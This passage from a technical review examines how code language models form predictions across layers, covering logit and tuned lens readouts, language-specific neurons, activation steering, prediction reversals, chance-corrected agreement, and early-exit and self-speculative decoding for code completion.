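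The two studies report different trends in the upper layers. Kargaran and colleagues measured how often a snippet's translation was closer to it than any other snippet was. Apart from a dip in the early layers, this share rose to about 0.9 just before the last layer. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation* measured plain similarity, which fell towards the top. Both results can be true, since all pairs may grow less similar while matching pairs remain the closest. The translated snippets use the same variable names, so a model could match many of them by name alone.

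C# was the best-aligned language overall in this comparison, and Python was among the worst. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) revisits the question, controlling for code length and for vectors that all point the same way. It also cites evidence that Python is a "universal attractor", meaning the language that models switch to when they don't write in the one requested. Models apparently default to Python even though C# is closest to the other languages internally.

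### Neurons for a single language

If the middle layers are largely shared, something has to make the output Go and not Java. Kargaran and colleagues searched for neurons that respond to particular languages, using a score called LAPE. For each neuron, it takes the share of tokens in each language that activate the neuron, rescales these shares to sum to 1, and computes their entropy:

$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_z p'_z \log p'_z.$$

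A low value means the neuron is active mainly for one or two languages. Most such neurons were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons exclusive to a single programming language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, which fits the late rise of the correct token.

Switching the neurons off gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1, it raised the model's error mainly on the intended language for most languages, but less clearly for C# and Java. In CodeLlama, it worked well only for English. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation* also found LAPE unreliable, and proposed a score that multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the model's error with respect to it. This selects neurons that affect the prediction as well as respond to the language. The table gives the share of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved within three attempts in each language, before and after the removal of that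 language's neurons:

| Language | All neurons | Without LAPE neurons | Without gradient-scored neurons | Without as many random neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C++ | 47.6% | 45.9% | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| Java | 49.4% | 51.5% | 27.4% | 51.2% |
| Python | 46.3% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 37.8% |
| Go | 34.8% | 33.9% | 4.3% | 32.9% |
| JavaScript | 40.9% | 47.1% | 23.2% | 40.2% |

(The random removals match the gradient-scored sets in size.)

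Go is the clearest case, since removing 315 neurons almost eliminated working Go programs but left Python at 44.5%. Removing Python's neurons also cut JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%, so they were less specific. This overlap doesn't hold across models, because removing the Python neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely affected JavaScript.

These experiments show that a model needs a small set of neurons to write working code in a given language, but they don't establish when the model selects that language, because a program that fails may still be written in Go.

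Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, changed which programming language a model writes. They averaged a layer's vectors over prompts for Python and over prompts for C++, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction to add during generation. Without this direction, CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B all tended to write Python when the prompt named no language. Adding it shifted the output substantially towards the chosen language, sometimes even when the prompt asked for the other one. Python was generally easier to induce than C++.

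The output language can therefore still change at the layer where Rahman and colleagues intervened. They tried every layer and kept the one that worked best for each model, but they do not report which layers these were. Success rates for all the layers would show the depth beyond which the direction no longer changes the language.

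## Predictions that appear, disappear and return

In most of the experiments above, the final token became easier to read with depth, but a prediction can also disappear and return. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *LayerSkip*, gave the first HumanEval problem to Llama 7B, a general language model that Meta released in 2023, and applied the logit lens at each of its 32 layers as it wrote the function. When the model produced `range`, that token already ranked first at layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

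A system that exited at layer 10 would therefore have produced the right token, but one that continued to layer 24 before exiting would have produced a wrong one.

Tokens in the completion needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average. Elhoushi and colleagues conclude that even a perfect early-exit rule could save at most about 26% of the computation. Their plot colours each token by the earliest layer that predicted it, so the average probably uses that layer too. The average would be higher if it used the layer from which each prediction no longer changed. For example, in a 20-token completion, counting `range` from layer 27 instead of layer 7 would alone raise the average by one layer.

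The word `for`, three tokens earlier, appeared only at the last layer. Elhoushi and colleagues consider it an easy token that shouldn't need so much computation, but a function body can start in many ways, whereas `range` is a natural continuation once the line has reached `in`. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues) reports a similar difference in answers to factual questions. When Pythia-6.9B, which also has 32 layers, correctly gave a three-token answer, the tokens first became the top prediction at about layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively.

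Elhoushi and colleagues write that intermediate layers sometimes "change their minds". One prompt can't show how often this happens. The phrase also implies that the model reached a prediction, rejected it and returned to it, but the top token can change for more ordinary reasons.

### Dips, reversals and replacements

Three observations are easy to confuse. In a dip, agreement with the final output over many positions falls from one layer to the next, as in PolyCoder after its early rise. In a reversal, the token the model finally outputs at one position ranks first, drops, and then returns to first, as `range` did. In a replacement, the correct answer ranks first in an upper layer but the model outputs something else. Measuring agreement with the final output can't reveal a replacement, because that output is wrong, so one has to track the correct token instead.

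A smooth curve doesn't rule out reversals. In this invented example, M marks a match with the final token:

| Position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | M | – | M | M | M |
| B | – | M | – | M | M |
| C | – | M | M | – | M |
| D | – | – | M | M | M |
| E | – | – | – | M | M |
| Agreement | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

Agreement rises by 20 points at every layer, although A, B and C all lose the final token once. The curve hides this because it shows only the difference between gains and losses. If $F_\ell$ is the share of positions that start to match between layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, and $B_\ell$ the share that stop matching, then

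$$\mathrm{agreement}(\ell+1) - \mathrm{agreement}(\ell) = F_\ell - B_\ell.$$

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. It plots separately how often predictions change from wrong to correct ("fix") and from correct to wrong ("break"). In the upper layers, fixes increase more than breaks, so the gain in accuracy there does not come from large numbers of tokens changing in both directions. The same plot for a code model would show how common reversals like that of `range` are.

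The gap between the first-match layer and the settling layer also reveals reversals, because the two layers differ only if the token loses the top rank in between. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) measured this gap on questions whose answer was in one of several documents. When the relevant document was in the middle of the input, the right token first reached the top rank at a similar depth as when the document was elsewhere, but took many more layers to settle. This is a small single-author study, but it would be easy to repeat with code by moving a function's definition to different places in a file.

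A dip can occur even when the model's leading prediction stays the same. Suppose that after one layer the running total gives newline a logit of 5.0 and `)` a logit of 3.0. The next feed-forward sub-layer adds 0.1 to newline and 0.5 to `)`. Newline still leads, by 5.1 to 3.5, and a logit lens would return it both times. But the sub-layer's own top token is `)`, so the method that Haider and colleagues used on PolyCoder would count a mismatch.

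### Agreement by chance

A logit lens can produce a misleading dip too. Suppose newline is the model's final prediction at 15% of positions, and the readout at layer 4 is newline at every position, regardless of the code. Agreement at layer 4 is then 15%, even though the readout doesn't depend on context. If the readout at layer 10 is always a token the model never outputs, agreement falls to zero. Agreement rises again in the upper layers, where the readout is newline at the positions where the model finally predicts it.

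At those positions, the sequence is match, mismatch, match, as it was for `range`. Here, however, layer 4 also returned newline at the other 85% of positions, so its matches carry no information about the code.

This baseline is simple to calculate for any layer. Let $s_\ell(v)$ be the share of positions where token $v$ ranks first at layer $\ell$, and $f(v)$ the share where it is the final token. If the two were unrelated, expected agreement would be

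$$b_\ell = \sum_v s_\ell(v)\,f(v) \le \max_v f(v).$$

A readout that ignores context can therefore never be expected to agree more often than the most common final token occurs. To correct for chance, one can use Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two sets of labels:

$$\kappa_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{agreement}(\ell) - b_\ell}{1 - b_\ell}.$$

In the newline example, agreement and $b_\ell$ are both 15% at layer 4, so kappa is zero. If the layer instead returned newline at 60% of positions and `)` at 40%, and `)` was the final token 10% of the time, the baseline would be 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 10% = 13%. An agreement of 30% would then give a kappa of about 0.2. Shuffling, which compares each reading with the final token from a different, randomly chosen position, gives nearly the same baseline without a formula.

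### Frequent tokens in early layers

Gupta and colleagues found that early layers do favour common tokens, at least under a tuned lens. They gave GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B passages from English Wikipedia, cut off at random points, and sorted each layer's top tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens, which make up about a quarter of the text, accounted for more than 75% of the top tokens at Pythia's first layer but about a third of its final predictions.

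Almost 80% of the first-layer readings that were among the ten most frequent tokens differed from the final prediction, as did close to 100% of those outside the hundred most frequent. Gupta and colleagues describe this process as "guess, then refine". In their account, early layers guess common tokens because they lack enough context, and later layers replace those guesses.

The chance baseline suggests that the first layer's guesses are better than guesses that ignore context. Guesses that ignored context could be right 20% of the time only if `the`, the most common final token in Pythia, made up about a fifth of all final predictions, but it makes up only 4–5% of the text. The first layer must therefore be using some information about the position. This information most likely comes from the current token, since `the` often follows `of` but rarely follows itself.

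The results by part of speech fit this account. In both Pythia and Llama 3, determiners such as `the` first became the top prediction around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final token if the final token was a function word or punctuation mark. The order was similar when Gupta and colleagues used the last time a token reached the top rather than the first. Punctuation is far more common in code than in prose, so early matches may be more common in code too.

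One objection is that a tuned lens would favour common tokens anyway. If a vector contains little useful information, the lens that best matches the model's output predicts roughly the average output, in which common tokens rank highest. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of `the` to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and `the` was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. This is good evidence that the loss alone does not explain the bias. It is less clear whether the result also rules out averaging, which depends on the information in the vectors as well as the weight given to one token in training.

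`range` often follows `for i in`, so a guess would explain why it appears at layer 7, but not why it disappears about fifteen layers later. Keeping the loop header and changing the rest of the file could test whether it was a guess. If `range` ranks first at layer 7 even in files where the loop goes over a named list, the early prediction comes from the common phrase rather than the problem to be solved.

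### Echoes of the input

A raw lens can also return the input token, as Belrose and colleagues found in BLOOM and OPT-125M. Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector back into logits. If $w_x$ is the vector for input token $x$, then before the first layer, and leaving aside normalisation and any position information, the logit of token $v$ is

$$z_v = w_v \cdot w_x, \qquad z_x = \lVert w_x\rVert^2.$$

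When a model embeds and decodes tokens with the same matrix, the lens usually scores the input token highest at first, because no other token's vector points in exactly the same direction. A much longer vector could still score higher. The lens keeps returning the input token until the layers have added enough to outweigh it. Llama 7B uses separate matrices for embedding and decoding, and Elhoushi and colleagues attribute its irrelevant early predictions to this mismatch. The lens is still decoding the input token, using weights that don't match the token's embedding.

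If a token follows itself at 4% of positions, a layer that only repeats its input scores 4%, and the score falls once layers stop repeating the input. Excluding every position where the final token equals the input token would show whether this repetition explains the early agreement. The `range` reversal remains after this exclusion because the input at that position was `in`.

### When the readout loses the token

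Alternatively, the vector at layer 24 may still have led to `range`, but the unembedding matrix could no longer decode it. Belrose and colleagues measured how well a readout trained for one layer works at another. In Pythia 12B, the map trained for one layer worked almost as well at neighbouring layers, and worse where the statistics of the vectors differed more (a rank correlation of -0.78). The raw lens in effect applies the last layer's readout to all the others, so it should improve fairly steadily with depth.

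An unsuitable readout is therefore a good explanation for nonsense at layer 3, but a weaker one for a token that is readable at layer 20 and not at layer 24, because something would have to change abruptly between those layers.

Reading the same position with a tuned lens would help show whether the prediction really changed. If `range` stayed on top at every layer, the raw lens had probably failed to detect a token that was still there. If `range` also disappeared and returned under the tuned lens, the evidence for a real change would be stronger, because that lens is trained to match the final output, which pushes it towards `range` at every layer. Some dips remain under a tuned lens, as in Keeler's accuracy curve for CodeGen, which fell at three layers.

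A more direct method does not use the readout. Gupta and colleagues copied a vector from a prompt about the sentiment of a sentence into the same layer of a multiple-choice question. When they copied it in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. Above a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens had placed this change at about the right depth in three of the four models, but too late in Llama 3. To test `range`, one could copy the vector from layer 24 into a prompt that normally continues differently. If the model then wrote `range`, the information was present at layer 24, regardless of the lens output.

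Some brief reversals may also occur because a layer partly cancels what the previous one added. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, these additions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about -0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues strengthened the first layer's contribution, the next layer's correction also grew, so the correction is a response to that contribution.

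A token that ranks first after a single layer may therefore do so because of something that the next layer partly removes. This would explain brief changes in the top prediction better than it explains `range`, which ranked first for about fifteen layers and lost that position in the last third of the model. Patrawala and colleagues found the strongest corrections in the first two-thirds.

### Correct answers replaced near the top

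Upper layers may actively remove a correct answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that this happens when language models count letters. They gave twelve models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

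Linear probes did much better, recovering the correct count at the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, including on words absent from the probes' training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The model had evidently not carried all the information there, which could explain part of the errors without any suppression.

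Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and measured

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer}).$$

They attribute increases in this gap to components that suppress the correct answer. In percentage points, the increases near the top were:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward sub-layer, second-last layer | 4 | Negligible |
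| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward sub-layer, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

However, the gap can also grow when the correct answer loses no probability. If the wrong answer goes from 10% to 50% and the correct one from 5% to 20%, the gap widens from 5 to 30 points, although the correct answer has become four times as likely. The choice of prompts also guarantees that the gap increases somewhere. The model got all of them wrong, so the gap has to be positive in the final layer, and it is close to zero in any layer where neither answer has much probability yet.

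Datta and colleagues report that the last layer raised the probability of the favoured wrong answer by about 30% in Qwen and 7% in LLaMA. If these are percentage points for the same prompts, the table implies that the correct answer gained about 13 points in Qwen's last layer (30 minus 17) and lost less than one in LLaMA's. "Suppression" would then be a misleading name, because the last layer mainly boosts the wrong answer. It is also unclear how often the correct count ever ranked first, as it must have done for the wrong answer to replace it.

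Datta and colleagues also used activation patching, copying components' outputs from a prompt with the right context into one with an altered word or letter. Patching one attention head in Qwen made the result 10–15% worse. They place this head in the last layer, but label it layer 32 in a model that has 36 layers. This is some evidence that a component works against the correct answer, but weaker evidence that the component is in the last layer.

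Other experiments leave little doubt that models can suppress tokens, which is often the right behavior. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined prompts in which one name appears twice and the other name is the correct continuation. The output of certain attention heads lowered the repeated name's logit, and replacing that output with its average weakened the models' preference for the correct name. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), a model listed several answers to one question, and attention in the deeper layers suppressed the answers the model had already given. Code offers many similar cases. For example, after `open(path, mode="r", `, a model should not write `mode` again.

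A word's probability can thus fall in the final layers because the model is working correctly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* prompted a 28-layer model not to use a particular word. The word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell when the model avoided the word, but kept rising when the model used it. Exiting at layer 25 would have increased the risk of producing the forbidden word.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested the hypothesis that feed-forward sub-layers in layers 28 to 35 suppressed the wrong answer. It patched each sub-layer's output and recorded the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers separately, because a change in the gap between them doesn't show which one changed. The sub-layers mainly raised the right answer, and the paper withdrew the hypothesis. The same measurement at layers 20 to 26 of Llama 7B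 would show whether something lowered the log-probability of `range` or only raised that of a competitor.

### PolyCoder's early rise

The chance baseline could explain PolyCoder's early agreement if its low feed-forward sub-layers mostly return one common token. Newline is a plausible candidate. Haider and colleagues used every prefix of every line, so one input per line is the complete line, which is usually followed by a newline. Their lines average 15.54 tokens in Python, 12.83 in Go and 13.15 in Java, so newline would be the next token for about 6.4%, 7.8% and 7.6% of inputs. A sub-layer that always returned newline would agree with the final output at roughly these rates, if the model predicts newlines about as often as they occur and its vocabulary has a single token for them.

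This would explain why the early rise looks alike in all three languages. It would also explain why the band of agreement around layers 4 to 6 appears for both short and long prefixes, since some lines end at almost every prefix length.

There are reasons to doubt that newline accounts for the early peak. Gupta and colleagues found common tokens in early layers only with a tuned lens, and Haider and colleagues used a readout closer to a raw lens. Also, if the peak is 20% instead of 7%, newline could account for it only if the model predicted newlines far more often than they occur.

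An echo of the input token is less likely here than in other studies because the readout leaves out that token's own vector, so a feed-forward sub-layer would have to promote the token. The third possible explanation is that low layers complete common sequences of tokens. Haider and colleagues prefer this explanation for short prefixes.

Comparing the top tokens at layers 4 to 6 with the input and final tokens at the same positions would distinguish between these explanations. The experiment has to compute all of these tokens anyway.

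| Explanation | Top tokens at layers 4 to 6 | Agreement after shuffling positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One common token | Nearly always the same | Unchanged |
| Echo of the input | Same as the last token of the prefix | Falls to the chance level |
| Common sequences | Varied, and suited to the last few tokens | Falls to the chance level |

If agreement remains after the shuffle, the dip after layer 6 can be explained by the readout no longer returning a token that was correct about once per line, without assuming that any predictions were lost.

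## Code completion from intermediate layers

Early exit requires the software to decide at an intermediate layer whether that layer's predicted token is already the final one. Because of this, early exit has so far saved much less computation in experiments on code than readings of intermediate layers suggest, unless researchers trained the model for early exit or accepted worse completions.

### How a model exits early

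An early-exit system needs an exit head, which turns an intermediate vector into a token, and a rule for when to output that token. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) described the approach that later work on code builds on. After layer $\ell$, the system computes a confidence score $c_\ell$ between 0 and 1. If $c_\ell$ is at least the threshold $\lambda_\ell$, the system outputs the layer's top token. Otherwise it runs the next layer.

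Three scores have been tried: the gap between the two highest token probabilities, the cosine similarity between the vectors of successive layers, and the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether a layer's prediction matches the final layer's. The first requires a full unembedding at every layer checked. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, reports that one unembedding takes about as much computation as five ordinary layers in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

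Exiting early also means that some vectors needed by later tokens are never computed. When layer 20 processes a new token, its attention sub-layer needs the vectors that earlier tokens had on entering layer 20. If one of those tokens exited at layer 10, that vector doesn't exist. Schuster and colleagues instead copied the token's layer-10 vector to all the layers above, and each layer computed its own keys and values (the vectors that attention uses to look up earlier positions) from the copy.

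To measure this harm, they used an oracle, a rule that is given the last layer's answer in advance and exits at the first layer that matches it. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of only 1.53 of 8 layers per token and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 38.32 for the full model. Copying the keys and values themselves lowered the score to 23.02, so each layer evidently has to apply its own weights to compute them. The 1.53-layer average is not a good guide to code models, because this model was trained to predict from every layer and its decoder could also use a separate encoder that always ran in full.

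Mistakes near the start of the output did more damage because every later token depends on them. Schuster and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold at the start and relaxed it as the output grew.

### What each layer of a Java model can predict

In *When Neural Code Completion Models Size up the Situation*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) applied early exit to code completion. They fine-tuned a 12-layer GPT-2 on Java functions, froze it, and trained a separate exit head for each intermediate layer to predict the next token. For each token in the test functions, they recorded the lowest layer that predicted it correctly.

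| Lowest correct layer | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 9.0% |
| 6 to 11 | 19.2% |
| 12 | 0.9% |
| None | 14.5% |

(The shares add up to 98%, and the paper doesn't explain the missing 2%.)

The exit head at the first layer is right on more than half the tokens, whereas a tuned lens at that depth was right on only 9.0% in the 12-layer general model in *Darkness Visible*. Java functions are repetitive, which must account for some of the difference, but the exit heads are also much more powerful than a tuned lens. At GPT-2's dimensions, each has about 39 million weights, and it learns directly from the code. A head on layer 1 can therefore learn for itself which token usually follows `public` or `)`. It is in effect a linear probe, so its success doesn't show that the model itself has already predicted the token.

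Sun and colleagues calculate that tokens need 2.5 layers on average, so perfect exit decisions would save about 80% of the computation. This estimate is too optimistic because the average evidently leaves out the 14.5% of tokens that no layer predicts correctly, for which an exit rule would run all 12 layers. Including them raises the average to about 3.9 layers (0.855 × 2.5 + 0.145 × 12) and lowers the saving to 68%.

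The target is also the token in the file, not the model's own output. If layer 1 predicts that token correctly and layer 12 does not, the token still counts as needing only one layer. A rule that always chose the right layer would be more accurate than the full model, but it would need to know the correct code in advance. For the same reason, the full model's error rate is at least 14.5% and probably higher.

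### Exiting or abandoning the completion

An editor doesn't have to show a suggestion, so Sun and colleagues let their controller stop the completion, in addition to exiting or continuing. When it stops, the programmer sees only the tokens generated so far. For example, if the code so far is `text = name.` and nothing indicates which method comes next, stopping lets the programmer type the method name instead of reading a guess.

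The controller is a single linear classifier, shared by all the layers, that takes the current vector as input. During training, the correct action was "exit" if the layer's head predicted the right token, "stop" if neither this layer nor any above it did, and "continue" if only a higher layer did. In use, the controller exits or stops only if its confidence exceeds a separate threshold set for that action.

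Part of the evidence for stopping comes from a manual check in which two doctoral students judged 383 completions that began with a wrong token and 383 from randomly chosen places in the code. They accepted 4.2% of the first group and 46.7% of the second. The design explains part of the gap, because the students accepted a completion only if it matched the original code or did the same thing, and every completion in the first group differed from the original from the first token.

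Sun and colleagues tested the controller on GPT-2 and on a 20-layer CodeGen model with 350 million parameters, in Java and Python. With a threshold of 0.95, about 96% of its exits were correct, but it took only 27% of the opportunities to exit. Its stops were less accurate, and at a threshold of 0.9, nearly one in five came when the current layer or a higher one predicted the right token.

The savings were correspondingly small. Using both actions made generation 7% to 18% faster, or 11.2% on average, with a loss of about 1% in ROUGE-L. On Java, GPT-2 still ran 11.1 of its 12 layers, although 2.5 were supposed to be enough. The right token may often be readable at layer 1, but the controller usually didn't detect when it was.

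Looser thresholds made generation 44% to 84% faster but lowered ROUGE-L by 12% to 17%. At these settings, stopping alone sped up generation by 33.3% on average, compared with 23.6% for exiting alone. Unlike exiting, stopping reduces the model's work by having it write less code.

Surprisingly, acceptance did not drop much even as ROUGE-L fell. For CodeGen on Java, it rose from 39.8% to 46.2% at the loosest of the three settings that the students judged, while the average completion shrank from 8.6 to 6.4 tokens. Shorter completions are easier to accept but save less typing. The rise could also be due to chance if each group again had 383 completions. The changes for GPT-2 were all smaller than 2 points.

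### Training a model to exit early

Ilager, Briem and Brandic (2025), in *GREEN-CODE*, changed the model itself. They fine-tuned two general models, Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers) and OPT 2.7B (32 layers), on Java and Python files with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the prediction error when the model's own unembedding reads layer $i$, and $w_i$ is that layer's weight. All exits share this unembedding, which saves a good deal of memory. (The eleven extra heads in the 12-layer GPT-2 have over three times as many weights as the model.) Exits in the lower half of the model received 70% of the total weight, those in the upper half 20%, and the last layer only 10%. The first exit, at layer 4, therefore counted for more than the last layer.

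After this training, Llama had a CodeBLEU score of about 0.3 when it always exited at layer 10, compared with 0.4 at the last layer. CodeBLEU scores generated code from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the original in token sequences, syntax and how data passes between variables, without running the code.

Ilager and colleagues then trained a small network by reinforcement learning to choose between exiting and continuing, using only the current vector. The network received the full reward for exiting at the first layer whose token matched the last layer's, and a penalty for exiting earlier or later that grew with the distance from that layer. During training on Java, 59% of tokens in Llama and 50% in OPT first matched the last layer's within the first five layers. Since the exits were at layers 4, 6 and so on, the model could presumably stop at the first exit for these tokens.

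| Llama 3.2 3B | Energy saved | ROUGE-L, all layers | ROUGE-L, early exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java, loosest threshold | Over 50% | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Java, strictest threshold | 23% | 0.425 | 0.41 |
| Python, strictest threshold | 29% | 0.46 | 0.44 |

These savings are larger than those Sun and colleagues achieved for a similar loss, as one would expect from a model trained for the purpose. The loss depended on how much code the model was given. The strictest threshold lowered CodeBLEU by 5.3% when the model was given the first fifth of a Java file, and by 8.9% when it was given half the file.

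The energy figures may not carry over to a real code editor. Models normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens, but Ilager and colleagues turned this off in their main experiments because early exits leave gaps in the stored data. Both the full model and the early-exit version therefore did much more computation per token than they would in ordinary use. In a further experiment, they filled in the gaps, but they report only accuracy and the number of layers used, not energy consumption.

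Elhoushi and colleagues also trained with a loss at every layer and a shared unembedding, but gave the upper layers more weight. They also skipped layers at random during training. The first layer was never skipped, and the skipping rate rose with depth to 10% or 20% at the last layer, so that the model would learn to depend less on its upper layers. They measured the effect as perplexity on The Stack, the source code collection that Mekkes used. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives the correct next token, so a value of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens.

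| Model | Middle layer, before | Middle layer, after | Last layer, before | Last layer, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 968 | 2.99 | 2.15 | 2.14 |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.8 | 3.71 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3 8B | 295,000 | 3.75 | 2.56 | 2.37 |

Before the training, the middle layer of Llama 3 predicted code worse than a uniform guess over its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Afterwards, it predicted code almost as well as the last layer, which had changed little. Two models can therefore be about equally good at code even though their intermediate layers agree with their final predictions to very different degrees.

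The difference was just as clear in generated code. Without the training, Llama 2 7B mostly repeated the word "bridge" when generating a Python program from layer 20 of 32. With the training, it wrote a complete function and a `main` that called it.

For this reason, curves from models trained for early exit are weak evidence about ordinary models. The 59% of tokens that matched within five layers in Llama 3.2 can't be compared with the late rise in CodeGen-Mono or CodeLlama, because Ilager and colleagues explicitly trained those five layers to match. The heads of Sun and colleagues left the model unchanged, so their results do describe an ordinary model, as measured with a powerful readout.

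### Recent models without special training

Ordinary training, by contrast, seems to make final predictions emerge in later layers. When Elhoushi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on increasing amounts of text and code, its last layer improved on The Stack, but its middle layer became much worse unless they added the exit loss. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) compared copies of Pythia-12B saved during training and found that its middle layers became less similar to the last one as training continued.

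They also tested how much computation newer models could save without any special training. Their oracle exited once a layer's logits were similar enough to the last layer's, and they chose the similarity threshold that saved the most computation while limiting the accuracy loss to 5%. On school mathematics problems, Llama 2 7B could skip 2.13% of its layers, Qwen3-8B 0.62% and Llama 3 8B only 0.04%. OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters could skip 4.48%, so the savings have not declined uniformly.

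Wei and colleagues included HumanEval when they measured similarity between layers and found that the type of task made little difference, but they did not run the oracle on code. Mamba-Codestral-7B, a code language model, was the least suited to early exit of the three models they compared by architecture. It was also the only one that isn't a transformer, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of training on code.

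These figures depend heavily on the readout. Wei and colleagues applied the model's own unembedding to every layer, which works badly in the middle layers of newer models. Kaplan also left the models frozen but trained a readout much like a tuned lens, which allowed early exits far more often. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a single exit at layer 14, halfway up the model, 29.3% of tokens in Python functions could exit early, compared with 21.8% in English explanations and 96.4% in arithmetic word problems.

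The readout must be trained on code to work on code. In a smaller Qwen model, a readout trained on English prose gave an acceptable token at 16.5% of code positions, compared with 62.2% for a readout trained on code. A token is acceptable if it belongs to the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the full model's probability, which is a looser standard than agreement. Kaplan set the exit threshold so that 90% of early tokens met this standard.

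With an exit rate of 29.3%, early exit would also barely reduce this model's compute on Python. If an unembedding takes as much compute as five layers, as estimated, the full model uses the equivalent of 28 + 5 = 33 layers per token. A token that exits early uses 14 + 5 = 19, and one that doesn't uses 28 + 5 + 5 = 38 because the failed check needs an extra unembedding. The average is 0.293 × 19 + 0.707 × 38, or about 32.4 layers, which is only 2% less than the full model.

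### Drafting with the lower layers

Elhoushi and colleagues avoided having to judge confidence by using the upper layers to check the lower layers' predictions, a method they call self-speculative decoding. In their model fine-tuned on code, the first 6 of 32 layers draft 12 tokens, one at a time. The other 26 layers then process all 12 positions in a single pass, reusing the results of the first six. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the full model's choice, replaces that token with the full model's, and starts a new draft.

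If the method chooses the most probable token at every step, it produces the same output as the full model. It is faster because, with a single user, most of the time goes into moving the model's weights through memory, and checking 12 tokens together requires moving them only once.

The acceptance rate, which is the share of drafted tokens that the system keeps, measures agreement indirectly. It is lower than the agreement per token, because one mismatch discards the rest of the draft, including tokens that might have been right. If every drafted token agrees with probability $a$, independently of the others, the expected acceptance rate for a draft of $d$ tokens is

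$$\frac{a + a^2 + \dots + a^d}{d}.$$

Solving this for $a$ gives the fifth column for the three models tested on HumanEval:

| Model | Drafting layers | Tokens per draft | Acceptance rate | Implied agreement | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned on code | 6 of 32 | 12 | 45% | 87% | 1.82× |
| Llama 2 7B | 8 of 32 | 6 | 67.1% | 89% | 1.83× |
| Llama 2 13B | 7 of 40 | 4 | 57.0% | 79% | 1.66× |

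The model with the lowest acceptance rate, 45%, has nearly the highest agreement per token. Its acceptance rate is low because its drafts are the longest. If its agreement per token were 45%, each round would yield fewer than two tokens for the work of about 98 layers. That would be slower than running the full model, which doesn't fit the measured speed.

Agreement of 87% with the full model is remarkably high for layer 6 of 32, but the model had learned to predict from that layer. Even this agreement was too low for the lower layers to write code unaided. When Elhoushi and colleagues used layer 6 without checking its output against the full model, generation was five times as fast, but ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, fell from the full model's 0.0513 to 0.0035. ROUGE-2 is a poor measure of code, since even the full model scores close to zero, but a 93% drop is too large to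 dismiss. At 87% agreement, an unchecked draft matches the full model for only about seven tokens on average before the first difference.

### From matching tokens to working programs

High agreement can go with a broken program because a program usually has to be right as a whole. Suppose each token that an early-exit system writes matches the full model's choice with probability $p$, as long as all the earlier tokens match. If mismatches are independent of each other, the probability that a program of $n$ tokens is identical to the full model's is

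$$P(\text{identical}) = p^n.$$

For a function of 100 tokens, 99% per-token agreement gives a 37% chance of an identical program. At 95% agreement the chance is 0.6%, and at 87% it is about one in a million. A 90% chance requires about 99.9% agreement.

The independence assumption is probably false, because mismatches tend to cluster in difficult code. If 100 programs of 100 tokens each contain 100 mismatches in total, agreement is 99%. None of the programs is identical to the full model's version if each has one mismatch, but 90 are identical if all the mismatches fall in ten programs. An average agreement of 99% is consistent with both results, as well as with the formula's 37%.

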